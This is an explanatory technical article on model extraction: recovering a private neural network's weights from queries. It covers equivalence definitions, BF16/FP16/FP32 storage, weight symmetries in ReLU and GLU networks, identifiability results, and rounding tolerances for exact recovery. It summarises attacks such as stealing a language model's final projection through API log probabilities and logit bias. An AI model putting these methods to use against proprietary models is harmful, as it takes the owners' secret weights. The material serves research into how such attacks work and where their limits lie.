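# Functional equivalence and exact parameter recovery in model extraction: what BF16, FP16 and FP32 storage allow

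## What is model extraction, and how are weights stored?

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a private machine-learning model, called the target, by someone who cannot open the file that contains it. Usually the attacker queries the target by sending it chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Some attacks also use physical traces of the computation, such as the power a chip draws while it runs. The problem matters to the many companies that keep their trained networks secret, but it began as a theoretical one, which *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) dates to a 1991 paper by Baum.

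A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixels of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Between layers, the network applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, write 784-128-1 for a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and a single output. This network has 784 × 128 + 128 × 1 = 100,480 weights, not counting biases.

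An extraction produces a second list of weights. One can judge it by comparing the two lists or the functions they compute. These comparisons can give different results, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject. Most attacks assume that the architecture (the number and sizes of the layers) is known. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the case where it is unknown. Daniely and Granot had solved this case in 2023 for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

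### Four goals, from strict to loose

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) set out the standard ordering of attackers' goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. The highest goal is exact extraction, which means recovering the target's architecture and every weight exactly. They call this goal "purely a strawman". In many kinds of network, including ReLU networks, different weights can produce the same function, most simply when the hidden units are reordered. No number of queries can distinguish between such networks.

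Functionally equivalent extraction is the next most demanding goal. The copy must match the target's output on every possible input, including inputs like random noise that the target would never receive in normal use. Jagielski and colleagues consider this the hardest goal possible using only inputs and outputs.

Fidelity is a looser goal. It is the probability that the copy and the target agree on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and in their experiments the two agree when they give the top score to the same label. Task accuracy is the loosest goal, since the copy only has to be correct, whether or not it agrees with the target. Fidelity and task accuracy conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. If the target labels a photograph of a wolf "dog", a copy with perfect fidelity must also return "dog", while a copy built for task accuracy should return "wolf".

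A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on every distribution, but a perfect score on a test set does not establish functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues construct a network of depth 2 and width 3k that returns a non-zero value on at most a fraction 1/pᵏ of its inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. With 8-bit pixels p is 256, so at k = 4 a network only twelve units wide can return zero on all but about one input in 4.3 billion. Random testing would almost certainly miss the exceptions. They also show that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, meaning that nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case. These are worst cases, and trained networks may be much easier to check. Still, an experimenter who tests only a sample of inputs has measured something weaker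 than functional equivalence.

### Equivalence with a stated error

Finite precision makes perfect equality an awkward standard for experiments anyway. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore put two tolerances into the definition. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

For an input drawn at random from S, the two outputs lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. So ε is the tolerated error, and δ is the maximum share of inputs on which the error may exceed ε.

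A value of ε means little without its δ and S. For example, if the target is f(x) = max(0, x − 0.50) and the copy is g(x) = max(0, x − 0.49), let S be the interval from 0 to 1, with every point equally likely. Both functions return zero up to x = 0.49. Above that, the copy's output is larger, by an amount that rises to 0.01 at x = 0.50 and then stays constant. The outputs never differ by more than 0.01, so the pair is (0.01, 0)-functionally equivalent. It is also (0, 0.51)-functionally equivalent, because the outputs are identical on the lower 49% of the interval. If S is instead the interval from 0 to 0.4, the pair is (0, 0)-functionally equivalent, the best possible score, even though one network contains the number 0.50 and the other 0.49.

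For the 784-128-1 network, after about 3 million queries, Carlini and colleagues report an output error of ε = 2⁻²⁶·⁴ at δ = 10⁻⁹ on inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. The largest error in any single weight was 2⁻²⁹·⁴, or about 1.4 billionths.

Later papers have changed the definition. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) divides the difference by the target's output, which makes ε a relative error. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only class labels. It calls two classifiers "ε-functionally equivalent" if their labels agree with probability at least 1 − ε, so ε is the largest share of inputs on which the labels may differ. Jagielski and colleagues would call this property fidelity.

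### Floating-point numbers

An error of 1.4 billionths sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how finely the target's file can express a weight.

Model files normally hold weights as binary floating-point numbers, which are scientific notation in base 2. UW PLSE's *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats* (2025), from a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, writes such a number as

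(−1)ˢ × 1.m × 2ᵉ

where s is the sign, e the exponent and m the fraction. The exponent picks out an interval from one power of two to the next, called a binade, and the fraction picks out a point inside it. Since the digit before the binary point is always 1 for ordinary ("normal") numbers, the format has no need to store it. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, call it the hidden bit. It accounts for a small nuisance in the literature, where BF16 has 8 bits of precision in some sources and 7 in others, depending on whether the writer counts the hidden one.

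More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give more numbers in each binade. Each binade is twice as wide as the one before but still holds 128 BF16 numbers, so the gap between neighbours doubles at each power of two. *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) gives the example of 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048, which are three consecutive BF16 numbers.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Smallest normal number |
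|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻¹⁰²² ≈ 2.23 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

BF16 came out of the Google Brain research group. It gives up precision to keep the range of FP32 because, according to Boldo and colleagues, training seemed more sensitive to the range of the exponent than to precision.

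The last column matters more for FP16 than for the other formats. Below its smallest normal number, a format has only subnormal numbers, which are evenly spaced, so relative precision falls as values shrink. In FP16 this starts at about 0.00006, a size that a small weight can easily have. FP16 is eight times more precise than BF16 for most weights, but BF16 has finer spacing for weights smaller than about 0.0000076.

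Most real numbers fall between two representable ones, and something has to choose. Rounding to nearest picks the closer neighbour. The gap between neighbours at a given size is one unit in the last place, or ULP, so rounding to nearest introduces an error of at most half a ULP. (*Scientific Computing on Itanium-Based Systems* cautions that standard references differ on the precise definition. The trouble arises around powers of two, where the gap on one side is half the gap on the other.)

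A weight of 0.02 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so it lies in the binade that starts at 2⁻⁶ = 0.015625, and each format stores the 0.28 in its fraction bits. BF16 divides the binade into 128 steps, and 0.28 × 128 = 35.84 rounds to step 36. FP16 divides it into 1,024 steps, and 0.28 × 1,024 = 286.72 rounds to step 287. FP32 divides it into 8,388,608 steps, and the nearest is step 2,348,810.

| Format | Stored fraction bits | Value stored for 0.02 | One ULP at this size |
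|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0100100 | 0.02001953 | 2⁻¹³ ≈ 0.000122 |
| FP16 | 0100011111 | 0.02000427 | 2⁻¹⁶ ≈ 0.0000153 |
| FP32 | 01000111101011100001010 | 0.0199999996 | 2⁻²⁹ ≈ 0.00000000186 |

None of the three formats can hold 0.02 exactly, and the stored value also depends on how the number was converted. *Comparing bfloat16 range and precision to other 16-bit numbers* (2018) describes the conversion from FP32 to BF16 as cutting off the last 16 bits. Doing that to the FP32 entry in the table leaves 0100011, which is step 35 instead of 36, so the stored weight becomes 0.01989746. Exact recovery means matching the number stored in the file, rather than the 0.02 it may have been converted from.

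The size of a ULP also differs greatly between formats. Within one binade, an FP32 ULP is 1/65,536 of a BF16 ULP and 1/8,192 of an FP16 ULP, so "within one ULP" is a much stricter claim about FP32 weights than about BF16 weights. Shi and Fu (2026) cite this difference in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* when they decline to compare formats by a common ULP threshold.

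### Storage, arithmetic and returned outputs

The phrase "16-bit model" may refer to the format of the stored weights, the format the hardware uses for arithmetic, or the format of the outputs returned to the person querying the model. These formats are often the same but can differ, and each affects extraction in its own way.

Despite its name, TensorFloat-32 (TF32) is an operation mode and not a type, according to NVIDIA, which introduced it with its Ampere chips. The weights are usually stored in memory as FP32. Just before a matrix multiplication, the hardware reduces each input to 8 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, then adds up the products in FP32. A weight stored with 23 fraction bits therefore enters the multiplication with 10, and the other 13 can at most affect how it is rounded. *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch,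 warns that multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix in this mode may return something different from the original matrix. By default, PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions, so a model's "FP32" label is not enough to determine the precision it computes in.

Computation can also use higher precision than the format of its inputs and outputs. One of PyTorch's attention routines takes FP16 or BF16 inputs, converts them to FP32 for the computation, and converts the result back, so only 16-bit values are visible from outside the routine.

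The choice of arithmetic format can matter far more than the choice of storage format. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the validation loss (lower is better) of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The loss was 4.55 with everything in FP32, 4.56 with BF16 weights and FP32 arithmetic, and 6.68 with BF16 weights and BF16 arithmetic. Rounding the weights therefore did almost no harm. BF16 arithmetic raised the loss because this model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to candidate next tokens, run to around 1,000. BF16 numbers are 4 apart just below 1,024 and 8 apart just above it, so scores closer together than that lose their ranking.

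Software also affects a model's outputs, even when the nominal precision stays the same. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran the weights of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under several configurations on 500 prompts. In FP32, two algebraically equivalent implementations of attention agreed to within 0.0001 in every logit. In BF16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the top-ranked next token changed on 8.0% of prompts. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the top-ranked token on 1.0% of prompts.

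This complicates the earlier definitions, which treat the target as a single fixed function. Someone who had all of the target's stored weights, bit for bit, but ran them on different software would sometimes get different outputs, so exact parameter recovery does not by itself guarantee that two running systems behave identically.

The returned output can be in a different format from the stored weights or the computation. A target may compute in FP64 and return BF16 numbers, or return only a class label. Shi and Fu distinguish the three formats in their experiments on GLU blocks, a component of many current language models that multiplies an activated projection of its input by a second, linear projection. They took a layer of Qwen3-0.6B, whose weights are stored in BF16, and queried it with computation and answers both in FP64, with FP64 computation and only the returned vector rounded,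 and with BF16 throughout. Converting a BF16 number to FP64 does not change its value, so the weights to recover were the same each time, while the accuracy of the outputs the attacker saw varied.

Earlier work had less need to distinguish storage precision from computation precision. Carlini and colleagues assume that the target "is specified and evaluated using 64-bit floating-point arithmetic", which sets both. That assumption limits where their results apply. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), query attacks of this family depend on high-precision targets and do not apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

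The word "exact" has no settled meaning in model extraction. Jagielski and colleagues describe their attack as recovering the weights of a two-layer network "exactly", given double-precision answers. When Carlini and colleagues reported results for that attack a year later, on a 784-32-1 network, the largest error in a weight was 2⁻¹·⁷, about 0.3. Their own attack had a far smaller error, 1.4 billionths, but how that compares with the gap between neighbouring numbers depends on the storage format. For a weight of 0.02, it is around a hundred-thousandth of the gap in BF16, three quarters of the gap in FP32, and some 400 million gaps in FP64. Shi and Fu set a stricter standard, under which every recovered entry, once rounded to the declared storage format, must equal the corresponding entry in the target. This requires a way to decide which entries correspond, and a recovery precise enough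 for each entry to round to the correct value.

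## Why can different weights produce the same behaviour?

Each query returns an output that combines the network's weights, and different weights can combine to give the same output. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. A network's symmetries follow from the formula of its layers and depend heavily on the non-linear function between them.

### Reordering and rescaling

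A ReLU network with m hidden units in one layer and a single output computes

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ) + d

Each term belongs to one hidden unit, with incoming weights w, a bias b and an outgoing weight a. The last number, d, is the output bias. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so reordering the units leaves the output unchanged as long as each unit keeps its own w, b and a.

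The second symmetry comes from the ReLU. For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weight by c cancels the change. Every unit can have its own c. In deeper networks the same thing works at each hidden layer. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, write it as

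W → MW, b → Mb, W′ → W′M⁻¹

where W and b belong to the layer, W′ is the weight matrix of the next layer, and M is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers.

Here are three sets of weights for a network with one input, two hidden units and d = 0.

| Set | Unit 1: w, b, a | Unit 2: w, b, a | f(0) | f(1) | f(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1, 3 | −1, 4, 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 27 |
| B | −1, 4, 0.5 | 2, −1, 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 27 |
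| C | 8, −4, 0.75 | −0.5, 2, 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 27 |

Set B is set A with the units swapped. Set C is set A with c = 4 for unit 1 and c = 0.5 for unit 2. The three networks give the same output for every input, yet no entry in set A equals the corresponding entry in set B or set C. In all three, the units switch on or off at the same points (x = 0.5 and x = 4), and the product of incoming and outgoing weight for each unit is the same (6 and −0.5), since c cancels out of both.

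The constant has to be positive, because max(0, −z) is active exactly where max(0, z) is not. The attack of Carlini and colleagues first recovers each unit's incoming weights up to an unknown multiple. They can ignore its size but have to find its sign, which in the general case took work exponential in the number of units. For tanh, an older S-shaped alternative to ReLU, the sign is free because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but the scale is fixed because tanh(2z) is not a multiple of tanh(z).

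The 784-128-1 network from the previous section has 128 free scales and about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orderings of its hidden units.

### Units that never activate

If the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes max(0, x − 2) always outputs zero, so its outgoing weight could be 5 or 5 million without changing the network's output. Deeper in a network, a unit can always output zero even when the inputs have no limits. ReLU layers pass on only numbers that are zero or positive, so a unit in the next layer whose incoming weights and bias are all negative can never activate.

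Dead units are a worse problem for exact recovery than rescaling, which leaves one unknown number per unit. Queries reveal almost nothing about a dead unit's weights except that they keep it switched off. Jagielski and colleagues point out that adding dead units to a network doesn't change its outputs, so even the number of units is not always recoverable.

Duplicate units cause a milder version of the problem. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, their outgoing weights affect the output only through their sum, so outgoing weights of 1 and 4 produce the same output as 2 and 3. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, gives this as a counterexample to unique recovery.

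### GLU blocks

In a GLU block without biases, one hidden unit contributes

p · σ(g·x) · (u·x)

to the output. The gate row g and the value row u are the unit's incoming weights, and the output column p holds its outgoing weights. The activation σ is often SiLU, which is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The block adds up these contributions, so its units can be reordered like those of a ReLU layer, with g, u and p moving together.

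The value row u is outside the activation, so multiplying u by any non-zero α and dividing p by α leaves the product unchanged. Because α can be negative, flipping the signs of both u and p is also a symmetry.

The gate row g is inside the activation, and SiLU does not scale the way ReLU does. Doubling g doubles z = g·x, which would double ReLU(z) but does not double SiLU(z) unless z = 0.

| z | SiLU(z) | SiLU(2z) | Ratio |
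|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.238 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.00503 | 0.0101 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.762 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 2.00 |

A fixed output column cannot cancel the change, because it would have to be divided by a different number for each input. Reversing the sign of the gate row g also changes the unit's contribution, by p(g·x)(u·x), because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z.

Shi and Fu use this to measure the length c of the gate row. They take half the difference between the block's outputs at x and −x. A unit's share of this quantity depends on c² times the combined effect of u and p when the inputs are small, and on c times the same effect when they are large. Dividing the small-input measurement by the large-input one gives c, which neither measurement determines alone. If σ were ReLU, the ratio in the table would be 2 for every positive z, and the gate row would have the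 same freedom as a unit in an ordinary ReLU layer.

A block in Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 1,024 outputs, which makes about 9.4 million weights. Each unit's free scale α affects all 1,024 entries of its value row and all 1,024 entries of its output column. Getting the 3,072 scales wrong could therefore make two thirds of the block's stored weights mismatch without changing its behaviour.

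### The final projection of a language model

The last step of a language model multiplies a hidden vector h, of length k, by a matrix W with one row per token. The result is the list of logits. If G is any invertible k × k matrix, then

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

Someone who sees only the logits cannot distinguish W and h from WG and G⁻¹h. For example, take k = 2, three tokens and h = (5, 1). With G = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], h becomes G⁻¹h = (4, −3).

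| Token | Row of W | Row of WG | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | 7 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (7, 4) | 16 |
| 3 | (2, 5) | (9, 7) | 15 |

According to Shi and Fu, the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) recovers the final projection matrix up to such a change of basis, so this ambiguity remains. The attack uses API outputs, such as the log probabilities of the top tokens, and a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

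G has k² entries, so for k = 1,024 the change of basis leaves more than a million numbers undetermined. Unlike a rescaling in a GLU block, this change mixes all the columns of the matrix. Some of this freedom may exist only because the matrix is recovered in isolation. In a complete copy, the earlier layers would have to produce G⁻¹h instead of h, and for many choices of G there may be no weights that make the architecture do this. For instance, many models normalise the length of the hidden vector just before the final projection, which conflicts with a G that stretches some directions more than others.

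### Does this make exact extraction impossible?

Jagielski and colleagues conclude from these symmetries that exact extraction from inputs and outputs is "fundamentally impossible" for ReLU networks, among others. For the two-unit network above, an attack that always recovered the stored weights would have to return set A when the target is A and set C when the target is C. But the two targets give the same output for every query, so the attack has the same data in both cases, and whatever it returns is wrong for at least one of them.

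This argument shows only that an attacker cannot pick out one member of an equivalence class, meaning a set of networks with the same function, when the outputs are the only evidence. Jagielski and colleagues say that an attacker can still hope to identify the class. An attack that returned set B for set A would have recovered everything of interest, since the order of hidden units does not affect what the network computes.

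The scale is different, because sets A and C contain different numbers. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as a physical trace of the computation or knowledge of the storage format, which can represent the weights at some scales but not others. Many attacks do not attempt this choice; the stated aim of *Navigating the Deep*, for example, is functional equivalence, not an exact replica of the target.

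The argument also doesn't show how large an equivalence class is. If reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, a functionally equivalent copy has the target's weights, reordered and rescaled. If there are other symmetries, the copy might have quite different weights.

### When the known symmetries are the only ones

A network is identifiable if its function determines its weights up to the known symmetries. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that tanh networks of any depth are identifiable under certain conditions. If two networks that meet these conditions have the same output for every input, they have the same architecture, and their weights differ only by reordering of neurons and sign flips.

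Fefferman and Markel outline the proof, which extends the network's output to complex inputs. A first-layer unit with weight w and bias b computes tanh((wt + b)/2) for an input t. This function becomes infinite at certain complex values of t, called poles. They are evenly spaced 2π/|w| apart, so their spacing gives the size of the weight. The poles of each later layer cluster around those of the layer before, which reveals the network's depth. The proof requires complete knowledge of the output, which a finite list of rounded answers does not provide.

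Its conditions are also awkward for stored weights. All weights and biases must be non-zero, and the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value. When one unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights must not equal any fraction p/q with q up to a bound that is at least 100 times the width of a layer. This condition exists because evenly spaced sets can merge into another evenly spaced set. For example, the odd integers and the even integers together make up all the integers.

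Nearly all real numbers satisfy these conditions, but BF16 numbers do not. A normal BF16 number is an integer between 128 and 255 times a power of two. For any two such numbers x and y, either x/y or y/x is therefore a fraction with a denominator of at most 255. So the theorem does not cover any BF16 network whose layers have three or more units. Such a network may still be identifiable, since the conditions are sufficient and Fefferman and Markel do not claim they are necessary.

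Phuong and Lampert's result covers ReLU networks with a single output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before. The 784-128-1 network meets these conditions. For each such architecture, they construct a network and prove that its function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling, at least among "general" networks. This class excludes degenerate cases and contains almost all weight settings.

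The proof uses the folds in the network's function, where its slope changes. First-layer units make straight folds. Folds from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, and these bends show which layer a fold came from. A fold's position then gives the unit's incoming weights up to scale. If the folds hardly cross, it may be impossible to assign them to layers, so Phuong and Lampert build a network with enough crossings. They therefore show that no other transformation preserves the function of every network of that shape, but a particular trained network could still have extra symmetries.

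*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) extends the result by giving sufficient conditions for a network's function to determine its weights up to the same two operations. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, drop the restriction to decreasing widths and no longer need to limit the comparison to general networks. They show that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of identifiable weight settings, meaning that any sufficiently small change to the weights of such a network leaves it identifiable.

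Each hidden unit has one free scale, so the number of independent values that can be recovered from the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the 784-128-1 network, which has 100,609 parameters including biases and 128 hidden units, this number is 100,481.

The "most" in the paper's title means that most architectures have identifiable networks, not that most trained networks are identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of networks that are minimal, meaning that no smaller version of the architecture computes the same function, but that still have continuous families of other weights with the same behaviour. An architecture can have open sets of both identifiable and non-identifiable networks, so knowing the architecture is not enough to tell whether a particular target is identifiable. Meyerhoff, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already found,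 in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, that the number of independent directions in which a network's function can change varies from one weight setting to another.

For GLU blocks, Shi and Fu do not prove that their list of symmetries is complete. They describe their search for gate directions as an empirical step and check its results against the real weights afterwards.

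### Equivalent networks that would not align

To bound the worst-case error of a recovered network, Carlini and colleagues first had to align it with the target by matching up the hidden units and choosing a positive scale for each one. They then compared the weights. For some networks this failed, even though the outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴) on all but a 10⁻⁹ fraction of inputs. They suspected that reordering and rescaling hidden units are not the only ways to change the weights without changing the network's behaviour. They then developed a second way to bound the error that does not compare weights, but it works only for small networks.

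Such equivalences do exist, and a simple one needs only two units:

max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2)

1 + max(0, 1 − x) − max(0, 2 − x)

Both functions are 0 up to x = 1, rise to 1 at x = 2, and stay there. The incoming weights are 1 and 1 in the first network and −1 and −1 in the second, so reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors cannot turn one network into the other. The functions agree because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Flipping the sign of a unit's input therefore adds a linear term, and here the two terms cancel except for a constant, which the output bias absorbs. A small change to one weight would break this example, unlike the families that Grillo and Montúfar found.

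An exact symmetry may not explain what Carlini and colleagues saw. The greedy matching procedure may have paired the wrong units. A unit that activates on fewer than one input in a billion could have completely wrong weights without affecting the reported figure. And 2⁻⁴⁵ is small but not zero. It is 128 times the gap between 1 and the next larger FP64 number. Identifiability theorems concern networks whose functions are exactly equal. Inverse stability is the separate question of whether networks with nearly equal functions must have nearly equal weights, and Phuong and Lampert explicitly distinguish it from their own question. Stability fails trivially when a unit's outgoing weight is 10⁻²⁰, because its incoming weights can then change a great deal while the output barely changes.

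### What rounding does to a symmetry

These derivations use real numbers, but a computer rounds after most operations. For example, rescaling the one-unit network f(x) = max(0, x) with c = 3 changes the incoming weight to 3 and the outgoing weight to 1/3, which BF16 stores as 0.333984375.

Let x = 1.0078125, the first BF16 number above 1, and round every result to BF16. The original network returns x unchanged. In the rescaled network, 3x is 3.0234375, which lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. The usual rule for ties rounds it up to 3.03125. Multiplying by the outgoing weight gives about 1.01239, which rounds to 1.015625. The two outputs differ by one ULP, even though the rescaling would not change the output in exact arithmetic.

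Reordering can have a similar effect, because a rounded sum depends on the order of its terms. Suppose three hidden units contribute 256, 1 and −256. BF16 numbers are 2 apart just above 256, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding −256 gives 0. If the unit that contributes 1 comes last, the total is 1. Hardware that adds in FP32 would get 1 in either order, though the last bits of an FP32 sum can also depend on order.

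The impossibility argument therefore needs a small correction for real computers. Two networks related by an ordinary rescaling may not produce identical outputs for every query, so the last bits of the outputs could in principle contain some evidence about the stored scale. To use that evidence, an attacker would need to know how the target's software orders and rounds its operations, since different software can change the same bits.

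Some symmetries remain exact under rounding. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so rescaling the network above with c = 4 gives exactly the same output, as long as no number becomes too large for the format or falls into its subnormal range. Flipping the signs of a value row and its output column in a GLU block also leaves the output exactly the same, because rounding to nearest works the same way for positive and negative numbers. Shi and Fu undo both kinds of change before comparing value and output weights entry by entry.

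## How close must a recovered weight be for rounding to return the stored value?

Suppose an attacker has resolved all the symmetries, so that each recovered number is an estimate of one particular stored weight. The stored weight must be one of the numbers its format allows. Rounding the estimate to the nearest allowed number therefore returns the exact stored weight if the error is small enough, and a wrong number otherwise.

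### The half-gap rule

If a stored weight w satisfies 2ᵏ ≤ |w| < 2ᵏ⁺¹, its binade is 2ᵏ wide. A format with p fraction bits divides that binade into 2ᵖ equal steps, so neighbouring numbers in it are 2ᵏ⁻ᵖ apart.

An estimate rounds to w if it is closer to w than to either neighbour, so its error must be smaller than half the gap, which is 2ᵏ⁻ᵖ⁻¹. The half gap is constant within a binade, but the weights almost double from bottom to top, so the tolerated relative error falls from 2⁻ᵖ⁻¹ to just over 2⁻ᵖ⁻². *ULPs, Relative Error, and Machine Epsilon* gives the same range, written as ½ × 2⁻ᴾ to 2⁻ᴾ, where P also counts the hidden bit.

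| Format | Half gap for a weight of 0.02 | Tolerance relative to the weight | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.000061 | 2⁻⁹ to 2⁻⁸ | 0.20% to 0.39% |
| FP16 | 2⁻¹⁷ ≈ 0.0000076 | 2⁻¹² to 2⁻¹¹ | 0.024% to 0.049% |
| FP32 | 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.00000000093 | 2⁻²⁵ to 2⁻²⁴ | 0.0000030% to 0.0000060% |

BF16 thus needs an estimate that is right to two or three significant digits, while FP32 needs seven or eight.

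Recovering extra digits can be slow. Carlini and colleagues' attack on ReLU networks includes a step that refines the recovered weights from FP32 to FP64 precision. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) timed this step in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*. In ten small networks trained on random data, it took 26% to 82% of the time needed to recover a layer's weights up to sign and scale. In networks trained on MNIST, it took up to 33 times as long as the rest of that recovery. Foerster and colleagues conclude that an attacker who only wants FP32 precision can skip the step.

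FP32 precision is far more than rounding needs to recover BF16 weights. If the weights are stored in FP32, however, an estimate held in FP32 is already one of the allowed values. Rounding can't correct it, so the estimate must already equal the stored weight.

### Exact powers of two

The rule needs a correction when w is an exact power of two, because the gap below w is then half the gap above it. For a BF16 weight of 2⁻⁶ = 0.015625, the next number up is about 0.000122 away and the next number down is about 0.000061 away. An estimate that is 0.000035 too high (0.01566) therefore rounds to the correct value, but one that is 0.000035 too low (0.01559) rounds to 0.01556396.

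Muller (2005), in *On the definition of ulp(x)*, shows that an estimate within half a ULP of the stored value is certain to round back to it only under some definitions of a ULP. William Kahan and John Harrison define the ULP of a power of two as the smaller of the gaps to its two neighbours, so any estimate less than half a ULP away rounds correctly. David Goldberg's definition uses the larger gap, so an estimate that is within half a ULP by his measure can round to a different number.

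Muller also recommends taking the ULP at the exact value, not at the approximation. Numerical analysts usually approximate an exact real number with a floating-point number. Model extraction reverses this, because the stored floating-point weight is exact and the recovered real number approximates it, so the ULP should be taken at the stored weight.

In each binade, one in 128 BF16 numbers is an exact power of two, compared with one in 1,024 for FP16 and one in about 8.4 million for FP32. If the fraction bits were evenly distributed, about 74,000 of the 9.4 million BF16 weights in a Qwen3-0.6B block would be powers of two.

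### Near-zero entries fail first

Attacks do not produce errors that shrink in proportion to each weight. Suppose instead that every estimate has a random error from the same Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 10⁻⁵. The chance of an exact match is the chance that the error is smaller than the half gap h:

P(match) = erf( h / (σ√2) )

where erf is the error function, a standard function found in most mathematical software. For a weight near 0.02 in FP16, h is 0.76σ, which gives about 55%.

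| Weight near | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 100% | 55% | 0.007% |
| 0.0005 | 15% | 2% | 0.0002% |

The BF16 entry for 0.02 is slightly below 100% because about one error in a billion exceeds the half gap of 6.1σ.

The smaller weight is recovered less reliably because the gap between neighboring stored values is 32 times narrower there, while the error is the same. An error of 10⁻⁵ is 0.05% of 0.02 but 2% of 0.0005. If averaging independent measurements were the only way to reduce the error, recovering the smaller weight as reliably as the larger one would take 32² = 1,024 times as many measurements.

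Exact recovery requires smaller absolute errors in small weights, even though the network's function is no more sensitive to errors in them than in large weights. Adding 10⁻⁵ to a weight changes the sum entering the next unit by 10⁻⁵ times the input, whether the weight was 0.02 or 0.0005.

Networks have many small weights, so the effect on a whole matrix can be large. Suppose the stored weights are also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. With the same error of σ = 10⁻⁵, about 88% would match exactly in BF16, 39% in FP16 and 0.005% in FP32. In BF16, almost all the mismatches would be among the 30% of weights smaller than 0.0078 in magnitude.

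The real share depends on how the weights are distributed. Foerster and colleagues found that networks trained on MNIST or on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, have many more weights close to zero than networks trained on random data. An attack tested only on networks trained on random data could therefore have a higher exact-match rate than it would on a network trained for a real task, even if its estimates were equally accurate.

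A match rate also depends on which entries it includes. For one of their targets, Shi and Fu count only entries that are at least 5% as large as the largest entry in their row. They warn that these rates are not comparable with their rates for all entries, which include those near zero.

### Tiny weights and zeros

Below 2⁻¹⁴, FP16 numbers are subnormal and evenly spaced, 2⁻²⁴ apart. The tolerance therefore stays at 2⁻²⁵, about 0.00000003, all the way to zero, whereas in BF16 and FP32 it keeps shrinking with the weight.

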